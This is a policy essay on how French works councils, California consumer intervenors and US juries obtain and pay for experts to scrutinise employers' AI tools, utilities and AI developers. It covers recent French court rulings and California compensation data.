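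The council may appoint a certified expert for this consultation, as OPPBTP's *Article L2315-94 du Code du travail* explains. This right applies only to projects that involve new technology or a major change to working conditions. Unlike the German presumption, it isn't limited to AI.

A body accredited by Cofrac, the French accreditation committee, certifies expert firms. The certification covers "quality of work and employment" (Fidal, *Les expertises du CSE*, 2018). A certified firm should therefore know how to study workloads and interview staff, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone there can test a forecasting model. A council may hire an uncertified data scientist, but must then pay the whole fee.

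The council chooses the certified expert by a vote and can write the specification. The expert tells the employer the likely cost, scope and duration, and has free access to the company, according to French Business Law's *Article L2315-81 of the French Labour Code*. Unlike a German council, a French council doesn't need the employer to agree to the person or the fee beforehand. An employer who objects has to go to court.

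For an expert study of new technology, the council pays 20% of the bill and the employer 80%. French Business Law adds that the employer pays everything if the council's operating budget is too small to cover its share, unless the council has moved surplus money into its social and cultural budget in the previous three years. If a study costs 40,000 euros and the council has 6,000 left, it can't cover its 8,000 euro share, so the employer must pay the full 40,000. But if the council had moved last year's surplus into its social and cultural budget to fund a staff holiday, it would have to find the 8,000 euros or do without the study.

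### Why delay matters more than the opinion

The Labour Code gives the council one month to give its opinion, or two months if it appoints an expert. The company and its employees' representatives can agree on different limits. Once the time limit passes, silence counts as an unfavourable opinion and the employer may go ahead.

The employer may also go ahead after the council has actually given an unfavourable opinion. It must explain what it has done about the council's suggestions, but the explanation can be vague. In January 2026, the council for the regional television network France 3 gave its opinion on an automated production assistant for control rooms. In May, CSE du Réseau France 3's *Résolution des élus CSE réseau France 3* (2026) described management's replies as mostly declarations of principle that lacked sufficiently precise commitments.

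A council therefore gets most of its bargaining power from making the employer wait. A company that has bought licences and announced a launch date may offer a training plan or limits on monitoring in return for an early opinion, but a company in no hurry has little reason to make concessions.

A works council has the most power when the employer makes a legal mistake, such as launching a tool before consulting the council. A judge may then order the employer to switch off a tool that hundreds of people already use, whereas consulting first would have delayed the launch by about two months.

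The time limit also restricts what the expert can find out. A council that lacks documents can ask a judge to order the employer to hand them over, but the request does not pause the time limit. The judge can extend it if the council had particular difficulty getting the information and applied before the deadline. Without an extension, an employer that sends the data in week six leaves the expert about two weeks.

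### Six rulings

The first five rulings came from judges who hear urgent applications. These judges can order an employer to end a plainly unlawful situation without first deciding the whole dispute.

| Ruling | Tools | What the council asked for | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanterre, 14 February 2025 (MetLife) | Several AI applications at an insurer | Suspension, more documents and more time | Suspension until the consultation closed |
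| Créteil, 15 July 2025 (Infopro Digital) | Generative AI for journalists, sales staff and support services | Consultation on generative AI | Suspension until the consultation closed, with a penalty of 1,000 euros a day |
| Paris, 2 September 2025 (France Télévisions) | MedIAGen, a platform for using generative AI, and Raiponse, a chatbot for staff questions about HR | Consultation, suspension of both and a long list of documents | Consultation and suspension for MedIAGen, at 1,500 euros a day each; nothing on Raiponse; no documents |
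| Nanterre, 29 January 2026 (CS Group) | Napta and Cornerstone Skills, which record skills, find staff for projects and produce CVs | Consultation, suspension and compliance with its vote for an expert | Consultation and suspension, at 500 euros a day each; no decision on the expert |
| Paris, 10 February 2026 | Copilot 365, Microsoft's office assistant | Consultation, by appointing an expert | Annulment of the vote for an expert |
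| Paris Court of Appeal, 21 May 2026 | An editorial assistant that transcribes, corrects and rephrases text and suggests headlines, plus the use of ChatGPT | Suspension until consultation | Suspension until the consultation closed |

In the first case, Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre's *Metlife Europe Designated Activity Company* (2025), the tools included Synthesia, which generates video, and Finovox, which looks for forged documents. The works council sued in June 2024. The company opened a consultation in September but kept introducing the tools before the council had answered. It called this a pilot phase, but the judge held that it was the first use of the tools. *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l'IA*, by CMS, a law firm that writes for employers, warns companies that calling something a pilot won't necessarily spare them a consultation.

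The Créteil judge was the first to rely expressly on the introduction of new technology, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*. Before 2018, the Labour Code had referred to important projects likely to affect jobs, pay, training or working conditions. Seven weeks after the Créteil decision, the Paris judge held in Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 02 septembre 2025* (2025) that, under the present wording, the technology need only be one that may affect workers, and that AI is manifestly new.

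France Télévisions argued that MedIAGen only gave staff safer access to AI products they were already using, and that nobody had to use it. About 800 people had used it since the spring of 2024, and the company wanted to open it to everyone. The company undermined its case in its own presentation, where it promised that MedIAGen would make operations more efficient and let employees build assistants for particular tasks.

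The council lost on the Raiponse chatbot because it had already given an opinion on the first version in 2022. The second version replaced the chatbot's older language software with a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The council feared that wrong answers might lead staff to give up their rights. The judge found that this risk wasn't new, since the first version had answered only about 85% of questions correctly, and that the update only added subjects and documents.

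That reasoning is weak, because the old version's error rate doesn't show how often the new one is wrong, or whether employees would notice its errors. An expert could have tested both versions on the same few hundred questions. But the council could get an expert at the employer's expense only if it had a right to consultation, and it lost that right partly because nobody had shown that the new version was different.

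In the CS Group case, the judge found that the new software did little more than the product it replaced, which already used AI. The judge based the decision on two other facts (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, *Ordonnance de référé rendue le 29 janvier 2026*, 2026). Only two business units had used the old product, whereas the new software was for everyone. Managers had also told the council that they would use the data in annual reviews and in decisions about project staffing and training.

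CMS's *Déploiement de l'IA* objects that under this approach, technology no longer has to be new to count as "new technology". The criticism of the wording is fair, but the approach suits lay overseers well. Council members don't need to understand a matching algorithm to prove from meeting minutes that managers will use its results in annual reviews.

The appeal ruling of May 2026 carries more weight than the others because it came from a higher court. The court held that technology is new if it is new to the company, even if it is common elsewhere or employees had already used AI on their own initiative. The facts closely resemble those at Infopro Digital, although Flichy Grangé doesn't name the company.

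The dispute between employers and unions continues. ActuIA's *IA à la RATP* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the union CFE-CGC filed a formal warning at RATP, the Paris public transport operator, over what it called a failure to consult on AI.

### The weaker right to an expert

Judges have been more willing to order consultation than to grant councils' requests about experts. The CS Group council voted for an expert on 17 September 2025 and later asked the judge to make the company comply. The judge said the request belonged in a different procedure. More than four months after its vote, the council had won a consultation but still had no order requiring the company to answer the expert's questions.

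The council had also asked the court, as a fallback, to appoint its own expert to examine the algorithms and report within two months on whether they could be used to monitor or assess employees. The judge didn't consider this because the council had won on its main request.

In the Copilot case, the council tried to open the consultation by appointing an expert, arguing that the assistant was an important project that changed health, safety or working conditions. CMS's *Copilot 365 n'est pas un projet important* reports that the council lost partly because employees were using Copilot voluntarily in a four-month trial, and the company had not yet decided to introduce it permanently. The judge also found that the trial had at most a very limited effect on working conditions, because it didn't concern specific tasks or jobs. The judge considered the council's fears about disappearing jobs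 and more intense work too hypothetical, and found that higher productivity was not in itself a danger to health.

CMS approves of this ruling and argues that a council has no role unless a technology has foreseeable effects on workers. Without such a limit, every minor software feature could lead to a two-month study. But if the council has to prove the effects before it can have an expert, it has to do much of the expert's work itself.

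A trial is the best time to measure how a tool changes people's work, since the employer can still change its mind. But after the Copilot ruling, a council that asks for an expert during a short trial may be too early, and if it waits until the trial ends, managers may already have decided. A sensible compromise would be to open the consultation when the trial ends and require the employer to give the expert the data from the trial.

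There is still little evidence that judges are split over experts. *Déploiement de l'IA* calls the case law on experts more mixed than that on consultation, but it cites only the Copilot ruling, in which the council had relied on the rule about important projects instead of the one about new technology. CMS thinks the council would have lost under either rule, but that is less certain now that the Court of Appeal has read "new technology" so broadly.

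Councils can also lose their expert through a badly worded vote. On 11 February 2026, the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such disputes, ruled that an employer can challenge a vote that doesn't state the legal basis for the study. According to FGTA-FO's *Veille juridique du 27 février au 12 mars 2026* (2026), some council members in this case had said that the council would pay if management refused, while others wanted the company to pay under the rule on important projects, which left open which kind of expert they were appointing.

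### What happened at Infopro Digital

The Infopro Digital case shows what a council can gain from winning in court and then hiring an expert. The group publishes trade magazines, including *Le Moniteur* and *L'Usine nouvelle*, through two subsidiaries with separate councils. Most of this account comes from statements written by the employees' representatives and published by two journalists' unions, so it gives management's reasons only as its opponents described them.

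Management had introduced AI tools and was encouraging staff to use them without training. For months, both councils unanimously asked for a consultation on generative AI, but management replied that it was not a new technology and was unlikely to affect jobs or the organisation of work. The councils sued. The Créteil court ordered the company to switch off all the generative AI tools it had provided until the consultation closed, and awarded each council 5,000 euros in damages, according to SNJ's *Le tribunal dit stop au déploiement de l'Intelligence artificielle générative*.

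The company switched off only two tools, ChatGPT and one called Digi, and did so at the end of August, about six weeks after the order. It opened the consultation in late September. Both councils appointed the same firm, Addhoc, which spent two months studying how every department used generative AI. SNJ-CGT's *Déploiement des outils d'intelligence artificielle générative (IAg) à Infopro Digital* (2025) describes its reports as damning. Addhoc found that management's plan was largely incomplete, that management did not know how AI would affect the different jobs, and that employees had too little information, no training and not enough say.

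Both councils gave unfavourable opinions. Management rejected their requests for a charter on AI and for regular consultations as the project developed, but promised a training plan, which the representatives thought might be far too small. By 9 December, management had told staff that the two tools were available again. The court case and the expert had kept the tools out of use for about three months, and the training plan was the only concession they produced.

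In May 2026, the company announced that it would cut all 19 permanent sub-editor posts. It planned to create five posts for editors who would work with AI on 26 titles. In SNJ-CGT's *Infopro Digital* (2026), the representatives pointed out that management now cited technological change as a reason for the cuts, after arguing for months that AI wasn't a new technology. Management also cited falling print runs, so AI may not have been the main cause. Still, the consultation had given the councils no way to stop the cuts.

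The councils appointed experts again to examine the job cuts. At a meeting on 8 July, the experts had no reports to present, because management had not given them all the documents they needed. The missing material included usable time-clock data and a full description of how articles were checked before and after the reorganisation. The representatives and unions had been asking for this material for nine weeks.

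On 7 July, the regional labour authority wrote to management, demanding many of the documents the experts had requested and urging it to extend the procedure by at least a month. Three days later, management postponed the next meeting, according to SNJ-CGT's *PSE à Groupe Moniteur* (2026). The experts had known what they needed, but management gave way only after a public authority asked too.

### Whose side the experts are on

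When a French works council hires an expert firm to study new technology, the employer pays at least 80% of the bill. Only the council can hire the firm again, so any bias that comes from the hope of future work should favour the council. Some firms also have old ties to the unions, whose members hold many council seats. Syndex, one of the best known, has long been close to the CFDT, one of the largest union confederations. In a 2025 brochure, Syndex says that an expert helps the council carry weight in its discussions with management, which sounds more like the role of an ally than that of a neutral examiner.

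A council should therefore treat a damning report with some caution and rely most on the findings it can check. Employees at Infopro knew whether they had received any training, but they couldn't so easily check whether management had thought about the effect of AI on every job. Management conceded something on training, perhaps because the expert's finding there was the hardest to deny.

The Infopro councils don't seem to have let Addhoc, the expert firm, decide what they wanted. The unions had been asking for a charter for years before Addhoc arrived, and the councils were still asking for one afterwards. They used the reports to support these demands and invited all staff to a presentation of the findings. Addhoc may have given them better evidence without changing their minds about anything important. That protects them from expert capture, but it also means they might not have listened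 if Addhoc had found the tools harmless.

Advisers can influence a council much earlier, when it looks for legal grounds to demand a consultation. Despax (2026), in *Consultation du CSE sur l'IA*, points out that every compulsory consultation must cover environmental consequences. She recommends using this requirement to open a consultation when management calls AI just another tool, a trial or a technical update. This tactic could work well, but a council that mainly fears for jobs may then spend part of its two months on electricity use. Council members can also buy legal advice from an AI chatbot, which the publisher Éditions Tissot launched for them in March 2026 (*Les Éditions Tissot lancent leur IA juridique destinée aux élus du CSE*, Echo du Mardi, 2026).

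### Cost and delay

French employers disputed experts' fees long before AI. The separate health and safety committees that the CSE later replaced could appoint experts but had no money of their own. Employers paid the whole fee, and an employer who challenged it in court also paid the committee's legal costs. CMS's *La modération judiciaire des dépenses du CHSCT* describes the many resulting lawsuits over how far employers could contest the fees.

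Paying 20% of the cost gives councils a reason to care about the price. Deputies who wanted employers to keep paying the full cost argued in the Assemblée nationale in 2017 that studies were already rare. The labour ministry counted about 1,300 a year for 26,000 committees, or one per committee every twenty years. This is good evidence against the claim that committees appointed experts for everything, but it doesn't show whether individual studies were too expensive. The average also probably combines large companies that had frequent studies with thousands of small ones that had none.

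Another amendment in the Assemblée nationale addressed small councils, which can't always afford a fifth of the expert's fee. It would have made employers pay the full fee in companies with fewer than 500 employees, or where the council's operating budget was below 50,000 euros. The present exception for councils that can't afford their share solves part of this problem, but it excludes those that moved a surplus in the previous three years, perhaps without knowing this would make them ineligible.

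Employers have a weaker case on delay, because they have caused much of it themselves. If CS Group had opened a consultation when its council asked for one in September 2025, the usual two months for a consultation with an expert would have ended in November. Instead, the company stopped the launch while it fought the case, and the consultation still hadn't begun at the end of January. CMS itself suggests telling councils about trials of AI tools in advance, since an informed council is less likely to demand a formal consultation.

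The judge capped the daily penalties at 90 days, so CS Group, which had 2,241 employees, faced at most 45,000 euros in penalties for defying each of the two orders.

The employers' better argument is that they can't easily tell in advance when they have to consult. A single ruling found France Télévisions right about Raiponse and wrong about MedIAGen. Companies now get new AI features in ordinary software updates, and a two-month consultation for each would be a serious burden.

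## California's payments to consumer groups that bring experts to utility cases

French works councils get their expert before the employer acts, but the employer can ignore the advice. In California, consumer groups' experts give evidence to a regulator that can stop a utility from charging what it wants. However, the groups usually have to pay the experts upfront, and they are reimbursed only if the regulator later finds that the groups helped it reach its decision.

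The governor appoints the five members of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which decides what private electricity, gas and water companies may charge. The consumer groups take part in its proceedings as *intervenors*, parties that can submit evidence and question witnesses. The commission began paying them in 1981, and a state law has governed the payments since 1985, according to the California State Auditor's *California Public Utilities Commission* (2013). The programme does not involve AI, but it has paid for ordinary customers' experts for more than forty years, long enough to show what happens when such payments become routine.

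### Why consumers are outmatched

A utility's biggest cases are general rate cases, in which the commission examines the company's operations and costs and sets what it may collect from customers. That amount depends heavily on forecasts, such as how many power lines will need replacing. The utility makes these forecasts and holds the data behind them. A customer who suspects that a forecast is too high needs an engineer or an economist to check it and a lawyer to question the utility's witnesses about it.

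No single customer has a good reason to pay for experts in a utility case. In one 2010 case, a group expected to spend about $150,000 on taking part. If its work saved a million households $5 each, no household would have gained enough to fund it alone. The utility would lose $5 million, so it has a strong reason to hire good experts.

Almost 20 US states have authorised payments to intervenors, though not all have put them into practice, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *Intervenor compensation* (2025). The fund, an environmental group that claims fees in California, argues that without such payments only wealthy parties can afford to take part.

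California also employs its own advocates for customers. In 2012, the commission's Division of Ratepayer Advocates had 137 authorised posts and took part in 176 proceedings. Its legal goal is to get the lowest possible rates consistent with reliable and safe service. That goal leaves out many things that particular customers care about. In one case, the California State Auditor found groups representing disabled people, farmers and all of San Diego County's utility customers, as well as the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, which wanted to protect a single road.

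### How a group gets paid

A group must first show that it represents customers, which it can do with bylaws that authorise it to speak for residential or small business customers. It must also show financial hardship, usually by comparing the cost of the case with the small amount each member stands to gain. Officials told the auditor that they keep both tests easy to pass so that more groups take part.

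Next, the group files a notice of intent that describes its planned work and estimates the cost. According to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Program*, the deadline is 30 days after the prehearing conference, an early meeting at which the judge organises the case. The group then takes part like any other party. Its experts submit testimony, its lawyers cross-examine the utility's witnesses, and it may negotiate a settlement for the commission to approve. Within 60 days of the decision that closes the case, the group can file a claim with a timesheet for all its hours. An administrative law judge and an analyst check the claim, and the commission votes on it, which by law should happen within 75 days.

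The commission pays only for a "substantial contribution" to its decision. A group meets this test if the commission adopted at least part of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. The group must cite the passage in its own evidence and the passage in the decision that reflects it. It can also qualify by adding something useful to another party's case. The commission has read the test generously. It has paid for rejected arguments because they gave it a different view of an issue.

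In the Sunrise Powerlink case, the utility wanted to build a high-voltage line between Imperial and San Diego counties. Rancho Peñasquitos Concerned Citizens, a group that existed only to take part in the case, argued against new transmission lines. The commission approved the project in December 2008, after three years, but still went on to award the group $461,000 of the $473,000 it had claimed.

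If the commission paid only for arguments it accepted, experts would have a strong reason to tell it what it already believed. Also paying for useful arguments that it rejected weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the commission still decides which of those arguments were useful.

Approved hourly rates depend on a person's role and experience. In 2012, an expert with three or four years' experience could receive $130 to $190 an hour, and a lawyer with the same experience $205 to $240. The utility in the case usually pays the award and then recovers it from customers through higher rates. An award of $300,000 would cost a million customers 30 cents each. The utility doesn't choose the expert and can't veto the fee, whereas a German employer has to agree to both unless a court overrules it.

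### What a group can win

The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a statewide consumer group, receives by far the most money from the programme. In May 2026, CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2026) awarded TURN the full $289,380 it had claimed for work in a case on how quickly utilities must connect customers to the grid. TURN had challenged a forecast by Pacific Gas & Electric, and the commission granted the company less than it wanted. Two other groups also claimed fees for work in the case, so they may share the credit.

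The case had opened in January 2024. TURN filed its claim on 31 October 2025, according to CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2025), and waited 195 days for the award. It may have waited more than two years for an award covering its earliest work on the case.

In July 2026, the CPUC did cut another TURN claim, but only by $405, awarding $64,190.63 of the $64,595.63 requested for a case about a Southern California Edison site agreement. In the same decision, it refused a 5% step increase in one lawyer's hourly rate, setting the rate at $590 instead of about $620. At that difference, 13 or 14 hours of the lawyer's time would account for the whole cut.

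General rate cases involve much larger sums. In one, TURN raised more than 60 issues and received $784,000, and the commission estimated that TURN's work had benefited customers by $354 million. In another, the San Diego group Utility Consumers' Action Network (UCAN) received $586,000 for work that the commission credited with about $130 million in savings. UCAN had hired two consulting firms, whose findings contributed to those savings.

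Such estimates are too high if the commission or its own advocates would have found some of the savings anyway. But if TURN was responsible for even 1% of the $354 million, customers gained more than four times what they paid for its work.

An expert can also help win a lower price without settling the technical dispute. In a recent case about the profits utilities may earn, the environmental group Sierra Club brought in its own expert. By the group's account, the commission voted 4–1 for the lowest returns on equity since 2006, but declined to "litigate the specific mechanics" of the financial models. Those returns were still well above what the group had recommended. The decision didn't establish whether the utilities' models were sound, so customers' experts will probably have to argue about them again next time.

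### Waiting for the money

Suppose a small neighbourhood group hires a specialist to check a utility's wildfire model. At $160 an hour for 300 hours, the group owes $48,000. If the case lasts 18 months and everyone then meets the legal deadlines, the award arrives almost two years after the work began. If the commission cuts the claim by half, the group must pay the other $24,000 itself.

Groups have covered the cost of a case in several ways before receiving any award. One community couldn't raise enough money, so its lawyer agreed to work unpaid during the case and risk getting little or nothing afterward. The Center for Biological Diversity took out two loans for the Sunrise case, which it had to repay from any award. TURN can pay for current cases with earlier awards, which a new group doesn't have.

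Some groups find out too late that they can't claim payment. The California State Auditor describes one that took part in a whole proceeding and asked for more than $45,000, then learned that it didn't qualify as a representative of customers. The judge should have ruled on this within 30 days of the group's early filing.

From 2008 to 2012, the commission decided only 6% of claims within its 75-day deadline, and 30% of its decisions were more than six months late. It pays interest on late awards, but very little. The auditor calculated that the commission owed about $560 in interest on one late award of $318,000, though its accountants had mistakenly paid $22,100.

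Groups still wait a long time to be paid. CPUC's *Intervenor Compensation Requests* (2026) lists 137 claims that were unpaid on 24 August 2026, worth about $20.6 million in total. Of these, 105 were more than 75 days old, including 41 that were more than a year old. Eight of the nine oldest, worth more than $1 million together, came from the Green Power Institute, a renewable energy programme that relied on these awards for all its income in 2011. Its larger parent organisation, the Pacific Institute, can presumably keep it going, but a neighbourhood group without a parent organisation might have had to give up.

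Groups also can't predict how much of a claim the commission will pay. These are some recent decisions:

| Group and case | Claimed | Awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TURN, connections to the grid | $289,380 | $289,380 | 100% |
| TURN, San Diego wildfire costs | $288,764 | $288,273 | 99.8% |
| Small Business Utility Advocates, Edison rate case | $299,762 | $151,101 | 50% |
| UCAN, San Diego and Southern California gas and electricity rates | $1,943,712 | $898,898 (proposed) | 46% |
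| Green Power Institute, wildfire plan rules | $16,525 | $5,574 (scheduled for September 2026) | 34% |

The second figure for TURN comes from an August 2026 CPUC decision, and the figure for UCAN comes from a CPUC proposal. The other two figures come from the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to Small Business Utility Advocates* and *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute*.

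A few decisions can't establish a pattern, but the totals from 2008 to 2012 are consistent with them. TURN received 94% of what it claimed, while groups outside the top ten received 67%. TURN may do better work, but it also knows from long practice which hours the commission will accept, so a newcomer with an equally good expert could still recover less.

### Padding and credentials

Paying by the hour gives claimants an incentive to overstate their hours. The California legislature ordered the 2013 audit partly to find out whether claims were accurate. From 2008 to 2012, the commission awarded $25.5 million of the $30.4 million claimed. Of 337 claims, it rejected only 6 outright but paid 80% at less than the full amount.

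The California State Auditor examined 20 of these decisions closely and concluded that the awards generally complied with the law. In those cases, the commission cut $788,000, or 13% of the money requested. It cut the most for hourly rates that were too high ($239,000) and for excessive or inefficient work ($230,000), and only $131,000 for lack of a substantial contribution. The auditors chose the 20 decisions to cover the biggest claimants and several industries, so these proportions may not hold for the whole programme.

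The commission's staff ask how long the work should have taken and compare the claim with what they saw in the case. The commission doesn't visit groups to inspect their records. A former official explained that if a group submits five pages containing one page of real analysis, the commission pays for one page. In one case, it cut 3.6 hours from the 7.6 that a group had claimed for reading documents, because similar groups had needed less time.

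The auditor preferred this method to field audits because someone who claims false hours can also falsify the timesheet. That seems right for routine work, but the method is less reliable for unusual technical work, because a judge may not know how long a good test of a wildfire model should take. A thorough expert could then lose money by doing more than the judge expected.

Utilities have also objected to groups receiving outside money. In 2003, one utility asked the commission to subtract private donations from a group's award, so that the group wouldn't recover the same costs twice. The commission saw no problem with donations, and no rule forbids them. Nine of the ten largest claimants gave the auditors answers indicating that they had not recovered the same expenses twice, but the auditors had limited power to check.

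The audit found much weaker checks on qualifications. Analysts said they looked up lawyers' licences and, from 2013, called previous employers, but they had no written procedure and couldn't document any of these checks. In 2011, the commission learned that UCAN's former executive director, who was claiming fees as an attorney, had been an inactive member of the California bar for more than 23 years.

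The commission may not have overpaid the man in the San Diego case. He had asked for $330 an hour for work in 2009 and 2010, and nobody needs a law licence to appear before the commission. With his experience, he could have received between $155 and $390 an hour as an expert. But the commission had accepted a professional title that anyone could have checked in a few minutes on the bar's website. If it missed that, it was unlikely to notice an expert who exaggerated their experience with a forecasting model, which is much harder to check.

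The auditor also told the commission to properly study market rates. The commission had based its hourly rates on a 2005 study with little data on many kinds of technical specialist. Its new study set separate pay ranges for legal staff, experts and advocates by level of experience. The new rates took effect in January 2021, more than seven years after the audit.

### A few groups that depend on the regulator

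Ten groups received 84% of the money awarded from 2008 to 2012, and TURN alone received half. The journalist Sforza reports that TURN was awarded $24.8 million between 2020 and early 2024. Before adjusting for inflation, that is nearly as much as the entire programme paid out from 2008 to 2012. TURN also accounted for about two-fifths of the money in unpaid claims in August 2026.

These awards made up 89% of TURN's revenue in 2011–12, so the commission that decides the cases TURN takes part in also rules on most of its income. An organisation in that position might avoid arguments that embarrass the commission, prefer cases with a good chance of payment, or hire experts whose style the judges like.

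Unclear rules make the dependence worse. In 2012, TURN and eight other groups asked the commission to explain how it decides whether hours are reasonable. The official in charge kept the question off the agenda of a public workshop and told them to file a petition. The chief judge later told the auditors that the existing guidance was adequate.

There is good evidence that TURN still fights utilities hard. According to Sforza, it recently helped to stop San Diego Gas & Electric from collecting $514 million from customers for wildfire work before the commission reviewed whether the spending was reasonable. But the commission has no reason to punish a group for opposing utilities, so a better test of TURN's independence would be how often it challenges the commission itself, and whether its awards are cut afterwards.

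Customers have little control over TURN either. A consumer group can qualify for payments through its own bylaws, whereas a works council's members have to be elected, and most of the people the group represents have probably never heard of it. According to Sforza, TURN has 12 lawyers and five policy analysts, who work on about 100 proceedings in a typical year. It therefore acts more like an expert body than a lay overseer. Customers have no vote on its priorities, such as whether to work on prices and leave wildfire safety to others.

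The programme is most useful for letting commissioners hear opposing experts answer each other. Like the novice Goldman describes, they then have much more evidence for judging between the experts. Lay people have more influence through small groups such as the Mussey Grade Road Alliance, whose members know what they want and hire help to get it, but late payment is hardest on these groups.

### Attempts to change or end such programmes

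A separate California programme pays people who challenge insurers' proposed rates. One group, Consumer Watchdog, received $1,427,280.80 in 2025, nearly all the money awarded that year, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The programme came under scrutiny as insurers began pulling back from the wildfire-prone state. In 2025, the state's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed new rules that he said would spread the money among more groups.

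Consumer Watchdog (2025) asked him to withdraw them. It argued that the proposal would do nothing to attract new intervenors, and compared it with a "crack down" by an earlier commissioner that had derailed public participation in the 1990s. Consumer Watchdog has a lot of money at stake, but its objection makes sense if newcomers stay away because they can't afford to wait for payment. Making it harder for the established group to claim would then leave insurers with less opposition. Paying part of the cost in advance would be more likely to bring in new groups.

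The US Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business practices, ran a similar programme from about 1975 to 1980. By the mid-1970s, campaigners had won broad rights to take part in federal agencies' proceedings, but the private foundations that had funded much of this work were cutting back. *Funding Public Participation in Agency Proceedings* (1980) describes a 1975 Supreme Court ruling that agencies needed specific approval from Congress before they could make the regulated industry pay. Congress authorised the Commission to compensate participants under the Magnuson-Moss Act. The payments then became a major issue in a bitter fight over what the agency should do.

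California's utility programme may have lasted longer because each award adds very little to customers' bills and is tied to a case with its own written decision. A federal agency that pays critics of business from its own budget is easy for opponents in Congress to attack. This explanation is plausible, but two programmes are too few to test it.

Massachusetts has recently tried a different design. *Massachusetts Regulators Open the Door for Community Voices in Energy Decisions* announced the state's Intervenor Support Grant Program, which offers grants to community groups, local governments and tribes that have lacked the money or technical expertise to take part in energy cases. The grants can pay for lawyers, expert witnesses and consultants. If the state pays early enough, a small group won't need a loan or a lawyer willing to work for free. But the state will have to judge applications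 before it knows whether the work is any good, so it will probably waste some money that California's test would have saved.

### What AI regulation would need

Programmes like California's could already pay for scrutiny of some AI. Suppose Southern California Edison asked the commission to let it charge customers for software that predicts which power lines will start fires. TURN could hire a data scientist to examine the software's past predictions. It could also question Edison's witnesses about the software's errors, and claim back the cost if the evidence helped the commission. But the case would be about whether customers should pay for the software, so the commission might treat other objections, such as the software's effect on maintenance workers, as irrelevant.

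Most AI systems never come before a regulator the way utilities do in these cases. When a company decides to release a model or a hospital decides to buy a staff scheduling tool, there is no formal proceeding for an outsider to join. Paying for the outsider's expert would achieve little without four other things.

- **An open proceeding.** A public body has to have a decision to make, such as whether to approve a system, and must announce it early enough for others to prepare.
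- **Party status.** The consumer or worker group needs a right to submit evidence and question the company's experts. A chance to post a comment isn't enough, because nobody has to answer it.
- **Discovery.** This is the right to demand documents and data from the other side. For AI, it would have to include test results and logs, and often the running system, with rules to protect trade secrets and personal data.
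- **A decision with reasons.** California's judges can compare a group's testimony with the commission's written decision. If a regulator simply announced that a model was safe enough, nobody could tell whether an expert had contributed anything.

Paying for experts in AI cases would also require a different source of money. The commission can add an award to a utility's rates because it controls those rates, but AI developers set their own prices. A regulator could charge developers a fee that goes into a fund, but in the United States it would probably need a new law to do so. French cost sharing wouldn't transfer easily either, since it relies on employers giving each works council a budget.

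AI policy in the United States depends heavily on lobbying. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles over five years, and found that the vast majority represented corporate interests. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants AI regulation, and many of these lobbyists probably spent most of their time on other subjects. Even so, the imbalance resembles the one in utility cases, and lobbyists' technical claims, unlike expert testimony in those cases, don't face cross-examination.

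No government appears to run a programme that pays intervenors specifically in AI cases, and nobody seems to have proposed one in detail. Some proposals would instead have licensed verification bodies examine AI systems. Unlike these, an intervenor programme would let a group of users or workers choose its own expert and decide what to ask. To help small groups, it would have to pay at least part of the expert's fee before the case ended. Some groups in California have waited three years for payment, and AI systems change so quickly that a company might replace the model long before then.

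## Juries and paid experts in trials over Tesla's Autopilot and OpenAI

A US civil trial already offers much of what a consumer group would need to challenge an AI system. An injured person who sues a developer becomes a party to the case, can demand internal documents and data, and can bring experts to dispute the company's account. If the jury agrees, it can make the company pay. But unlike California's utilities commission, which must explain its decisions, jurors don't give reasons, so outsiders have to infer from the trial record what persuaded them.

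Jurors also have less control over the experts they hear than works councils or consumer groups do. A French works council chooses its adviser by vote and can write the specification for the adviser's work. Jurors hear only the experts the two sides have hired, on the points the judge allows.

### How expert evidence reaches a jury

Each side finds and pays its own experts. Lawyers can consult several and call only the one whose opinion most helps their case, so jurors may see one expert on each side even when nearly everyone in the field agrees. Experts' opinions may also shift towards the side that hired them, which psychologists call adversarial allegiance.

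Before the trial, the expert writes a report and the other side's lawyers question the expert under oath. The judge then decides whether the expert may testify, and on what. In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side calling the expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and applies reliable methods reliably.

A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been treating these requirements as matters of weight. When a judge treats a flaw in an expert's method as a matter of weight, jurors hear the opinion and have to discount it themselves, whereas they never hear an opinion that the judge rules inadmissible. The amendment therefore shifts some of the work of scrutinizing experts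 from jurors to judges, although most judges have no training in the expert's field either.

Experts who pass this test face cross-examination at trial. Under Rule 706, a judge may also appoint a neutral expert and divide the cost between the parties, but judges rarely do this. A neutral expert would help jurors choose between two witnesses with equally good credentials, but jurors might defer to the neutral expert so readily that the appointment would largely decide the case.

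### The stalled rule on AI output

Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover the output of an AI system if nobody testifies as an expert about it. Suppose the nurses sued their hospital over unfair shifts, and a manager showed the jury the rota tool's report that night shifts were evenly shared. The report would look like an expert's finding, but the nurses' lawyer couldn't cross-examine the software, and the manager might not know how it produced the result.

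The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft would have required machine-generated evidence of this kind to meet the standards of Rule 702. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to the law firm Proskauer. Some commenters saw no problem that needed solving yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

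On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the proposal and redrafted it. The new draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system had reliably produced the evidence, and would allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. It would also require advance notice to the other side.

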